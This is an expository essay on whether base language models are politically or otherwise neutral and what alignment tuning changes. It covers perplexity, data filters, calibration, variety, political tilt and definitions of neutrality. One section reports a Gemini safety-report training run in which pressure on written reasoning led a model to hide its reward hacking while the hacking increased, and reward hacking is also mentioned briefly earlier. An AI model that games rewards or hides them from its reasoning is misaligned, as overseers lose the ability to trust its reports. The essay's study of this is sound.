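If lower perplexity made a model better in every respect, the base model with the lowest perplexity would be a strong candidate for the most accurate model in step 4. Two AI companies debated a similar idea in late 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes training as building a compressor, since a program that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits, and argues that developers should use perplexity in shared safety standards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI then called on AI labs to agree on limits to how smart their systems get.

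Perplexity seems to capture something general. Raschka is struck by how well it still matches performance in real use. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that models with downloadable weights become more capable at a given perplexity about half as fast as the best such models do overall. The estimate hardly changed whether perplexity was measured on code, web text or other data.

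But a measure that misses half of the progress misses a lot. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply of 4 December, says that perplexity does not capture anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind this reply. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

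| OpenAI model | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a minimum level of ability but doesn't set a maximum. These scores describe models after further training, so they can't show how well the base models answered questions. But two of the four models scored higher than GPT-4.5, which had the best base model by this measure.

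Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured its 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. Code may be a good test of general ability, but a score on it can't show whose opinions a model reproduces. Anthropic used its own data and units, so nobody can tell from the two companies' curves whose models predict better.

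Suppose that model P has an average loss of 2.0 on encyclopedia text and 3.2 on forum posts, while model Q has 2.2 and 2.8. P has the lower overall loss if encyclopedia text makes up more than two-thirds of the test set, and Q does if the share is smaller. As with the two screening models and their clinics, the ranking depends on the mix of test data, which somebody has to choose.

The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores also vary with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. One model might treat "chocolate" as a single token and give it a probability of 1/8, while another might split it into two tokens and give them 1/4 and 1/2. Both give the whole word the same probability, but the average loss per token is 2.08 for the first and 1.04 for the second. Researchers can correct for this by dividing the total loss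 by the number of characters.

Perplexity can even rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 99.9%. Another answers 80 correctly and always gives its answer 80%. The first has an average loss of 0.69 and the second 0.50, so the second has the better perplexity. Almost all of the first model's loss comes from its ten confident errors. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows more generally that a more confident model will have a better perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to match.

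### Choices about the training text

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI assembled the training text for GPT-3. Most of it came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. OpenAI trained a classifier to tell ordinary pages in the archive from text the company considered good, such as Wikipedia, books, and pages linked in Reddit posts with enough upvotes. OpenAI then mostly kept pages that resembled the good text. About 93% of the words in the final corpus were English.

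OpenAI also weighted the sources differently. It trained the model on Wikipedia about 3.4 times over, but on less than half of the filtered web pages. A sentence in Wikipedia therefore counted almost eight times as much as a sentence on one of those web pages.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. The filter gave higher scores to articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. Its scores didn't match other standards of quality, such as factual accuracy or literary prizes.

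Later work suggests that this happens with other filters too. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran ten filters on websites whose owners had described themselves, using 10.3 million of these descriptions. Some quality filters in effect selected pages by topic, and filters meant to keep all English pages missed some from certain parts of the world.

Filters for offensive text can have the same effect. Google's C4 corpus, built for the T5 model, left out every page containing a word from a list of obscenities. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, used software to estimate each page's dialect and found that the list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% in white-aligned English. Other developers filter out dangerous material. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in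 *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, cite two studies in which this made models safer against attackers.

A developer can justify some filters by their results. For *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo and colleagues had a tuned Llama model rate 460,000 web pages for educational value, then trained a classifier to rate the rest. Models trained on the pages that passed scored higher on exam questions. This is a factual reason to use the filter if the model is meant to answer exam questions. A tuned model's ratings also helped determine which pages a base model was trained on.

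Training on everything would still require deciding how much weight to give each source. Suppose a retailer publishes a million product pages and a retired teacher writes ten blog posts. Counting every page equally gives the retailer 100,000 times as much influence as the teacher, while counting every author equally gives them the same influence. People who never write online have none either way. Few people would object to deleting a page that repeats one sentence a thousand times, but no fact about language determines how much weight the retailer should get.

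### Differences that survive later training

If base models differ in their values, they can't all be neutral. Christian and colleagues looked for such differences in reward models, which usually start out as language models. They gave 54 prompts to ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Half were questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and half asked about the worst thing. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. The researchers then compared how the models ranked 263 words that experts had sorted into two groups. "Agency" words, such as "success", concern individual achievement, and "communion" words, such as "love", concern relationships.

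On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. On the negative questions, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those from a Llama-based model included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. One developer used the same preference data for a model of each kind, yet the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

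Christian and colleagues found the same split in the next-token probabilities of a small Gemma model and a small Llama model, before and after instruction tuning. They then trained reward models from the two tuned versions, using identical data. With 77,000 preference judgements, the gap narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Roughly 100,000 judgements largely removed it. The gap between a third family, Qwen, and the other two remained even after that many.

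Random seeds are unlikely to explain the difference between the Llama and Gemma models, although they could produce some difference between any two models. In all 21 pairings of tuned Llama models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with tuned Gemma models (2 to 27 billion), Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love" relative to Gemma, and the gap generally grew with size. If larger models were all approaching a single neutral optimum, one would expect the gap to shrink.

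The study doesn't identify which decisions in base model training caused the difference, and one-word answers are a narrow test. It also doesn't show which of the two families is biased, since nobody has established how often a neutral model should prefer love to freedom. One of them could still be neutral, but a developer would need a standard outside the training data to tell which.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. One test checks for anchoring, for instance by seeing whether a model chooses a higher percentage when the question first mentions 74%. The researchers tuned two base models, OLMo and T5, on each of the two sets of instruction examples that developers had originally used to tune them. They used three random seeds for each pairing and measured 32 biases.

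Models with the same base had more similar biases than models tuned on the same instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when models resemble their own group more than other groups. The score was 0.104 when models were grouped by base model, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data, and 0.014 when grouped at random. Even the highest score is low, so the groups were loose, but the researchers found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had tuned. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as training text, so the text may not be the only reason for the gap between them.

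Three biases that Itzhak and colleagues tested were close to zero before tuning. One was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is. OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03 before tuning, and they scored −0.32 and 0.50 after their developers' tuning. Itzhak and colleagues infer that the base models had hidden biases that tuning brought out. The biases appeared only with tuning, which could also fit the view that base models are neutral, but that view doesn't explain why the same instruction data affected the two base models differently. A score near zero can also mean that a base model was not really answering the question.

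### Whether base models are politically centrist

The same doubt applies to the best-known evidence that base models are politically neutral. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots and five base models. Most chatbots scored left of centre, while the base models scored close to the centre. But Rozado called the result for base models inconclusive because those models often failed to answer coherently.

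Incoherent answers tend to look centrist because of how political orientation tests are scored. Suppose a test has 60 statements, 30 left-wing and 30 right-wing, and each answer moves the score one point to the left or right. A model that agrees with everything scores exactly zero. A model that answers at random will score within about 15 points of zero 95% of the time, on a scale from −60 to 60. Neither score reflects moderate views. A model that reproduced the views of a socialist half the time and those of a nationalist the other half could also average zero.

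Researchers can compare the probabilities a model gives to each answer in an opinion poll with the answers people give. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues did this with American polls in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) and found that base models came closest to groups such as moderates, people with lower incomes, Protestants and Catholics. This looks like better evidence of centrism than written replies, because the method doesn't require the model to write a sensible one.

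However, random choice could produce much the same result. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gave 43 models a US Census Bureau survey and found that many favoured whichever option was labelled A. When the researchers shuffled the options, the models' answers were spread almost evenly. The models therefore seemed to represent whichever groups of people had the most evenly spread answers. If moderates answer opinion polls more evenly than committed liberals or conservatives do, a model that picks options at random will look moderate.

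Researchers can avoid questionnaires by examining the text a model learned from. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled OLMo 2's training data and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. The models' positions on policy issues correlated strongly with the prevailing view in the data. This correlation doesn't prove that the text caused the leaning, but an earlier experiment makes it plausible. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues further trained small language models on left-wing or right-wing news and social media, and the models' leanings generally shifted toward those of the text.

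So the tests don't establish that base models are centrist, and the data give some reason to expect a lean to the left, at least in OLMo 2. The tests are also poor evidence that base models have any stable political position, because a base model's answer depends so heavily on the text before the question.

### The case for the base model as the more neutral party

A defender of base models can give up step 4 and still argue that a base model is more neutral than a tuned one. A base model is trained on the writing of millions of people, few of whom were trying to influence a chatbot. Nobody rated its answers on abortion or immigration. Tuning relies on a much smaller body of judgements, often from people following one company's instructions.

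A base model can also express a wider range of opinion than an assistant trained to give one measured reply. Given the opening of a socialist pamphlet, it will usually continue as a socialist might, and it will usually continue a libertarian pamphlet as a libertarian might. Someone who wants to know what arguments people make may therefore learn more from the base model. The filters and weights affect how common each view is, but a developer who counts Wikipedia several times over isn't deciding what the model should say about abortion.

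This is a strong argument that base models are less subject to their developers' intentions, at least where nobody has chosen the text with particular answers in mind. It is a weaker argument that they treat all sides equally. People rated much of the material, by voting on Reddit or scoring web pages, and some groups wrote far more of it than others. A model that imitates the web also reproduces any imbalance in it.

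A base model's variety is also less useful to someone who asks it a question, because the answer tends to match the way the question is written. Suppose one person asks in the style of a school textbook whether the moon landings were real, and another asks in the vocabulary of a conspiracy forum. A model that predicts text well will tend to give the first a textbook answer and the second a forum answer, since those are the most likely continuations. A developer who wants both to get the same answer has to add something to the prompt or train the model further.

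## What alignment tuning changes and when that is distortion

Step 5 of the argument is that alignment tuning can only move a model away from neutrality, towards the developer's values. If base models were never neutral, this step loses its main support. But tuning can still damage a model, and we need to know what tuning changes to judge whether it does.

### From rewards to new probabilities

Suppose that someone asks a base model whether the moon landings were faked. The model gives a probability of 0.5 to a reply that repeats popular doubts, 0.3 to a reply that explains the evidence for the landings, and 0.2 to a reply that only asks another question. (These figures are invented, and a real model has countless possible replies, but the arithmetic is the same.)

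To tune the model, the developer needs a score for how good each reply is. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. Raters compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to score replies so that the gap between two scores predicts how raters will vote. If the gap is g, the predicted share of raters who prefer the higher-scoring reply is 1/(1 + exp(−g)), which is 50% for a gap of 0 and 73% for a gap of 1. Suppose that the reply with the evidence gets a score of 1 and the other two get 0.

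A model trained only to maximise reward would give that reply every time. It would also learn to exploit any mistakes in the reward model, which researchers call reward hacking. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training maximises

average reward − β × KL(tuned, base)

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the tuned model's probabilities and the base model's, and β determines how much that distance counts. The best solution is

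new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". If β is 1, the three replies get weights of 0.5, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815, and 0.2. Dividing each weight by their total, 1.515, gives probabilities of 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13.

No other probabilities give a higher value of the quantity that training maximises. If p\* stands for the new probabilities and Z for the total of the weights, rearranging the formula shows that each reward equals β ln(p\*/base) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the quantity that training maximises gives β ln Z − β × KL(p, p\*) for any tuned model p. The first term is fixed, and the second is zero when p equals p\* and negative otherwise. In the example, the quantity is 0.42 at the optimum, 0.30 if the developer does not tune the model, and −0.20 if the model always gives the reply with the evidence.

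The smaller β is, the further the tuned model moves:

| | Repeats doubts | Explains the evidence | Asks another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Tuned, β = 10 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Tuned, β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Tuned, β = 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

The base model still affects how likely each reply is after tuning. The reply that repeats doubts is still 2.5 times as likely as the one that asks another question, because both have the same reward. A reply that the base model would never give remains impossible. Real tuning approximates this optimum, and developers usually measure the distance from a model already trained on written examples, not from the raw base model.

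The formula works for any reward, whether a developer rewards true answers, polite answers or answers that help a political party. In the example, tuning makes a true answer more likely, so step 5 is wrong if it means that tuning can only move a model away from the truth. Step 5 is right that somebody has to choose the reward, and choosing to reward true answers is a value choice. But whether astronauts landed on the moon is still a question of fact.

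### Fit to the original text

Tuning distorts a model only relative to some standard, when it moves the model further from that standard. The same change can move the model closer to another standard, so a claim of distortion is incomplete without specifying the standard.

If the standard is how well a model predicts the text it learned from, step 5 is almost exactly right. If the base model's probabilities match how often people write each reply, any change makes the predictions worse. In the example with β at 1, the average loss on such text would rise by about 0.12 nats. That matters to a historian who wants to know what people on a forum would have written, but not to somebody who wants to know whether the landings happened. The developer can easily preserve the better predictions by keeping the base model and offering it alongside the tuned one. Tuning can make predictions worse even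 if the base model isn't neutral, because it can reduce a model's fit to slanted text just as it can to balanced text.

### Calibration

Tuning can improve a model's answers while making its probabilities less accurate. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and these match how often each answer is right on similar questions. A developer who rewards correct answers will give A an average reward of 0.6 and B an average reward of 0.4. With β at 0.05, the formula raises A's probability to 98.8%. If each model draws its answers at random from its own probabilities, the base model is right 52% of the time and the tuned one 59.8%. But A is still right only 60% of the time, so the tuned model's 98.8% greatly overstates the chance that A is right.

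The best-known measurement is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice exam questions, the gap between the probabilities the model gave its answers and how often those answers were right averaged 0.7 percentage points before tuning and 7.4 afterwards. These figures show that the damage can happen, but GPT-4 is several generations old, so they don't show how large it is in current chatbots.

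Calibration is measured against how often the answers are right, which is a matter of fact. The base model was better calibrated, so the change is a loss even if the base model was not neutral or perfectly calibrated. Developers can often repair much of the damage by rescaling the tuned model's probabilities to match its results on other questions, or by having the model state its confidence and rewarding those statements with a proper scoring rule.

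### Variety

Tuning can turn a mild preference among raters into a nearly fixed answer. Suppose that a base model gives two replies equal probabilities and that 73% of raters prefer the first. The tuned model gives the first reply 73% of the time with β at 1, matching the share of raters who prefer it, but 98% of the time with β at 0.25. At that lower setting, users rarely see the reply that 27% of raters preferred.

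West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, measured this kind of narrowing by comparing the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. When they asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base model's answers were much closer to an even spread. Meta's own tuned version answered 7 most of the time. The base model also gave 7 more often than any other number, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing tendency.

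They also had the models play two games against a program that could read the probabilities of their next moves. In rock-paper-scissors, the program played whatever would beat the model's most likely move. In hide-and-seek, it searched the model's most likely hiding place. The table shows the percentage of rounds the 70-billion-parameter models won, minus the percentage they lost.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
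|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, tuned on written examples only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, with preference and reinforcement training added | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's tuned version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Human opponents cannot see a model's probabilities, so these models would be harder to beat than the scores imply. The scores are still a fair measure of predictability, and the base model was the least predictable in both games at both sizes.

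The result for random numbers was less clear when West and Potts asked for ten at once. All the models then spread their answers more evenly, and at 70 billion parameters some tuned versions were more even than the base model. But the tuned models did this partly by avoiding repeats. Ten truly random draws from eleven numbers most often include three repeats, while the tuned models' lists most often had none.

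Someone who asks for a random number wants every number to be equally likely, and by that standard the tuned models do worse than the base model. A chatbot can easily avoid this loss by running a random number generator, but a similar loss is harder to avoid in creative writing. In a small contest with human judges, the base models wrote the most original poems, while tuning seemed to make poems more pleasant but less original. Whether that is a loss depends on the reader, since a greetings card company, for example, might prefer the pleasant poems.

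Variety is no advantage when a question has one right answer. Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that models tuned with a reward model handled unfamiliar inputs better than models trained only on written examples, but gave less varied answers. A developer may therefore have to accept less variety to get a more reliable assistant, or offer different models for different tasks.

### Capability

The alignment tax, the drop in a model's test scores from safety training, is often small or even negative. In OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the base model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exams and the tuned model averaged 74.0%. The Llama models that West and Potts studied generally did better on a popular leaderboard after tuning, but worse on tasks that require unpredictability. The size of the tax therefore depends on which abilities the tests cover.

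Tuning teaches a model to answer questions instead of just continuing the text, so its scores can rise even if it knows no more than before. The difference in scores between the base and tuned models therefore reflects both knowledge and instruction following, and a gain in one can hide a loss in the other.

Where alignment tuning weakens an ability, the loss is real for anyone who needs that ability. Sun and colleagues' method suggests that this alignment tax may be partly avoidable. Measuring the tax requires scores from before and after tuning, but it doesn't require assuming that the earlier model was neutral. If a base model wrote excellent code but expressed appalling opinions, a lower coding score after tuning would still indicate a loss of skill.

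### Truthfulness

Tuning can make answers more truthful. According to OpenAI's report, the GPT-4 base model scored only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, the test built around popular misconceptions, but the tuned GPT-4 scored much better. So the training that made GPT-4's probabilities less reliable also made it less likely to repeat misconceptions.

Raters can also reward answers for being pleasant. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) draws on an earlier experiment in which people predicted what a speaker would tell someone whose cake deserved one star out of five. When the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind, participants tended to choose indirect phrases such as "not amazing", which is literally true but leaves the baker with too high an opinion of the cake. If a developer's raters prefer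 such phrases, tuning will make them more common. That is a distortion if the standard is that the listener ends up with a true belief, but not if the standard is only that every sentence is true.

Murthy and colleagues tuned two models with two sets of feedback and two methods, for eight combinations in all. The balance between informing and pleasing changed most in the first quarter of training. The starting model seemed to affect the final balance more than the feedback or the method did. However, both starting models had already learned to follow instructions, so the result doesn't show how much a raw base model matters.

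A clearer case of distortion, in what a model wrote about its own work, appears in a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The passage describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

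If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126 for example, unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

This is distortion by a factual standard, because the model's written reasoning became a less faithful record of what the model did. A supervisor who relied on that reasoning would have thought that shortcuts were becoming rarer. People of any political or moral outlook can agree on this without knowing what values the model had before training. The comparison run also suggests that keeping the written reasoning out of the reward could avoid the problem.

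### Political tilt

Political tilt is harder to judge because the measurements often lack a clear starting point. Santurkar and colleagues' comparison with opinion polls suggested that tuning moves models to the left. But if base models chose poll answers almost at random, part of that movement comes from models gaining a position where they had none.

Alignment tuning can give a model a political tilt that its developer did not intend. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four datasets: TruthfulQA, claims based on Wikipedia, school science questions, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods that they had generated with other language models. Before training, they removed explicitly political items, about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of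 the other sets. They then tested the reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

The reward models gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size. Larger models usually favoured these statements more strongly. Three publicly available reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also favoured left-leaning statements.

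Left-leaning statements in the test may have been true more often, but that can't fully explain why the scores favoured the left. If one statement says that human activity is warming the climate and its partner denies it, a reward model trained on truth should score the first higher, and the scores did favour the left on climate and energy. However, the models trained on truth tilted most strongly to the left on labour unions and favoured the right on the death penalty, and facts alone don't settle either issue.

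Writing style might explain some of the tilt. If false statements and right-leaning ones both contain more words like "not", a reward model could learn to score both lower. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a much simpler model that uses only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the tilt for the generated facts but not for the other three datasets. They did not identify the cause of the remaining tilt, which may come from the base models, since reward models can inherit values from them. They used old models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, so larger models or other statements might give different results.

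Calling this tilt a loss requires a neutral baseline. A base model doesn't give rewards, so there were no earlier scores for the training to distort. The study instead treats scores as unbiased if the two sides get equal averages. That is reasonable for statements about the death penalty, but not when one statement in a pair is true and the other false. Developers can reduce a measured tilt by adding political examples to the training data, but they first have to decide what scores the two sides should get. Tests of political balance differ on this.

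The experiment is also evidence against the last part of step 5. Nobody designed these reward models to prefer left-leaning statements. A critic who infers from such a tilt that the developer wanted it may be mistaken, though the developer is still responsible for checking for it.

### How the same feedback can produce different models

Even after a developer has chosen a purpose and collected ratings, several tuned models may fit both equally well. Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. They did this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, for three tasks, including summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies.

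The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on test data. For helpful replies at the largest size, they predicted raters' choices 69.2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Across all tasks and sizes, the standard deviation was between 0.3 and 1.2 points.

The reward models disagreed much more when the researchers used them to choose replies. A language model wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best one. Two reward models built on language models from different seeds picked different replies more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful replies. Random picks would have differed 94% of the time, so the models did have a good deal in common. Some of the 16 replies may also have been about equally good. But reward models from other seeds gave the chosen replies clearly lower scores than the model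 that had picked them, so near-ties don't explain all of the disagreement.

As a language model learned during tuning to score highly on one reward model, its summaries became less like the ones that raters had compared, and the reward models disagreed more about how to rank them. This effect was strongest when the penalty for departing from the starting model was small. D'Amour and colleagues' point about image classifiers therefore also applies to tuning, which itself creates the new conditions in which equally accurate reward models diverge.

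Combining five reward models gave better results than using one, especially when they came from different seeds, but it didn't help with mistakes that all five shared. Summaries became too short when the developer tuned for factual consistency and too long when it tuned for quality. Both changes in length are distortions by the developer's own standard, since nobody wanted them.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely varying scores to a single correct answer about who created Superman. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it appears, because comparisons between replies determine only the gaps between scores. If one reward model scores every reply to a prompt 5 points higher than another does, the tuning formula gives the same probabilities with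 either model.

Errors in the gaps do matter. In a simulation with three possible replies and noisy rewards, tuning made the model worse 39% of the time. Reducing the influence of the less certain rewards lowered that risk to 0.15%. In the simulation, the developer knew how noisy each reward was, but in practice developers have to estimate this, for instance from how much several reward models disagree.

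Technical decisions about the ratings also affect what a model learns. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. Raters gave the same reply different ratings in about 85% of cases. The researchers then tuned seven models on the toxicity ratings, varying either the rating scale or how they handled disagreement. The table shows how much tuning changed the models' toxicity scores.

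| Scale or way of handling disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five-point scale, all ratings kept | −0.242 |
| Three-point scale, all ratings kept | −0.225 |
| Two-point scale, neutral ratings dropped | −0.198 |
| Five-point scale, average rating | −0.229 |
| Five-point scale, majority vote | −0.158 |
| Five-point scale, one rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Five-point scale, only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

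Keeping every rating gives a model more data, and requiring full agreement leaves very little, so the amount of data may explain some of these differences. It probably doesn't explain why averaging worked so much better than using one rater's answer, since both leave one rating per reply. An average reflects a minority's strong objection, which a majority vote discards. If two people find a reply harmless and a third finds it extremely toxic, the majority vote counts it as harmless, while the average moves towards the third person's view.

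Taking a majority vote instead of keeping all ratings changed the toxicity score by 0.084, while models tuned on women's ratings scored only 0.035 lower than models tuned on men's. A developer could therefore recruit a balanced group of raters and still lose much of what those raters contribute through the way their ratings are combined. GPT-4o-mini, which did the scoring, agreed with human experts 85% of the time, so small differences deserve some caution.

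Ali and colleagues recommend preserving disagreement among raters, and their results support this if the aim is to reduce toxicity as they measured it. But a developer who thinks a chatbot should avoid only what most people find offensive might prefer the majority vote, even though it reduces toxicity less. The ratings don't determine which aim is better.

### When no starting point is neutral

Even if no model is neutral, tuning can still make a model more distorted. If a bathroom scale reads 2 kg too high, and 5 kg too high after somebody drops it, the fall has made it worse. GPT-4 already had some calibration error before tuning, and tuning made it about ten times larger. Llama already gave 7 too often before tuning, and the tuned versions gave it more often still.

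The inference is stronger where there is no agreed right answer. Suppose a developer tuned a Llama-based reward model, which tends to favour "freedom", until it favoured "love" as much as Gemma-based ones do. This would change the model's values, but to call the change a distortion, a critic would need a reason to think the original preferences were better, beyond the fact that they came first.

Models may not have stable preferences for tuning to distort. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, inferred five models' values from their decisions in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to reveal an illness. They then asked the models for a fixed number of arguments about each dilemma, with the most important values first, and inferred their values again from the order. In the base models, the two sets of values were only very weakly correlated. Tuning modestly strengthened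 the correlation. But base models are bad at following instructions, so some may have ignored the request to put the most important values first.

Users can also object to tuning for reasons other than distortion. If a company secretly rewarded answers that favoured its own products, its customers could complain that it had hidden this from them, even if the base model had been unfairly hostile to those products and the tuning had made its answers more balanced.

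Musk's accusation that OpenAI was "training the AI to lie" also doesn't require a neutral base model. He could support it by showing that tuning taught the chatbot to deny things the evidence supports, which would be a serious charge even if the base model had denied them just as often. If he could show only that the base model gave a different answer, he would still have to show that the earlier answer was true.

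## What political neutrality in a chatbot can mean

If no language model is neutral by default, a developer can't make a chatbot neutral by leaving it alone. Somebody has to decide what a neutral answer would look like, and people who ask for political neutrality may want any of four things:

- *Neutral intention*: the developer doesn't design the chatbot to favour a side.
- *Accuracy*: the chatbot's factual statements are true, and it admits uncertainty where the evidence is unclear.
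- *Balance*: its answers present each main position with similar care.
- *Equal effect*: using it doesn't move people, on the whole, towards one side.

Readers can judge accuracy and balance from the answers alone. They need evidence about the developer to judge intention, and evidence about users to judge effect.

### One question about the minimum wage

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their state should raise its minimum wage to $20 an hour. An answer that lists four true findings, all supporting the increase, is accurate but not balanced. An answer that gives each side a paragraph is balanced in form, but it is still false if it says that no study has ever found job losses from a minimum wage.

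An accurate and balanced answer can still have an unequal effect. If 500 supporters and 500 opponents of the increase read it, and 40 opponents and 10 supporters change their minds, the increase gains 30 supporters. This could happen if most readers already knew the arguments against it. In a state where most people favour the increase, a company that opposes it might even order balanced answers in the hope of weakening that support. Its answers would be accurate and balanced, but its intention would not be neutral. A neutral intention can also produce a political lean, as when reward models trained only to prefer true statements came to favour left-leaning ones.

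Equal effect is the hardest of the four to defend as a goal. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the political philosopher John Rawls thought that nobody could be neutral in procedure, aim and effect at once, and that neutrality of effect was impossible. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that it would also be undesirable. Stray cites an experiment from early 2024 in which talking about politics with several language models made people more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade anyone. If a developer repeated the experiment and adjusted the model until the shift disappeared, the result would be a chatbot that tries to keep users from changing their minds, if necessary by hiding information or lying. Whether a shift is a sign of bias depends on why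 it happened, since people may have heard a good argument or the chatbot may have left something out.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The U.S. government has written a definition of neutrality into its purchasing rules. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires that models not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also forbids developers to intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

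The first principle requires accuracy, and the second is mostly about intention. The order doesn't require equal effect, so a developer whose model unintentionally leans to one side could argue that it has complied.

The order's best example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope, when users asked for pictures of them. Such pictures are inaccurate whatever one's politics. The order is harder to reconcile with truth-seeking where it counts incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI, because how far unconscious bias affects decisions is partly a factual question. A developer who thinks the evidence supports such a concept can't tell from the order whether truth-seeking or ideological neutrality comes first.

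On 11 December 2025, the president's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The guidance requires agencies to put the two principles into new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Vendors must supply at least a usage policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides and a way to report biased answers. For some uses, agencies may also ask for the model's standing instructions and the results of the vendor's own bias tests. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract, and under the order it must then pay for the model's removal.

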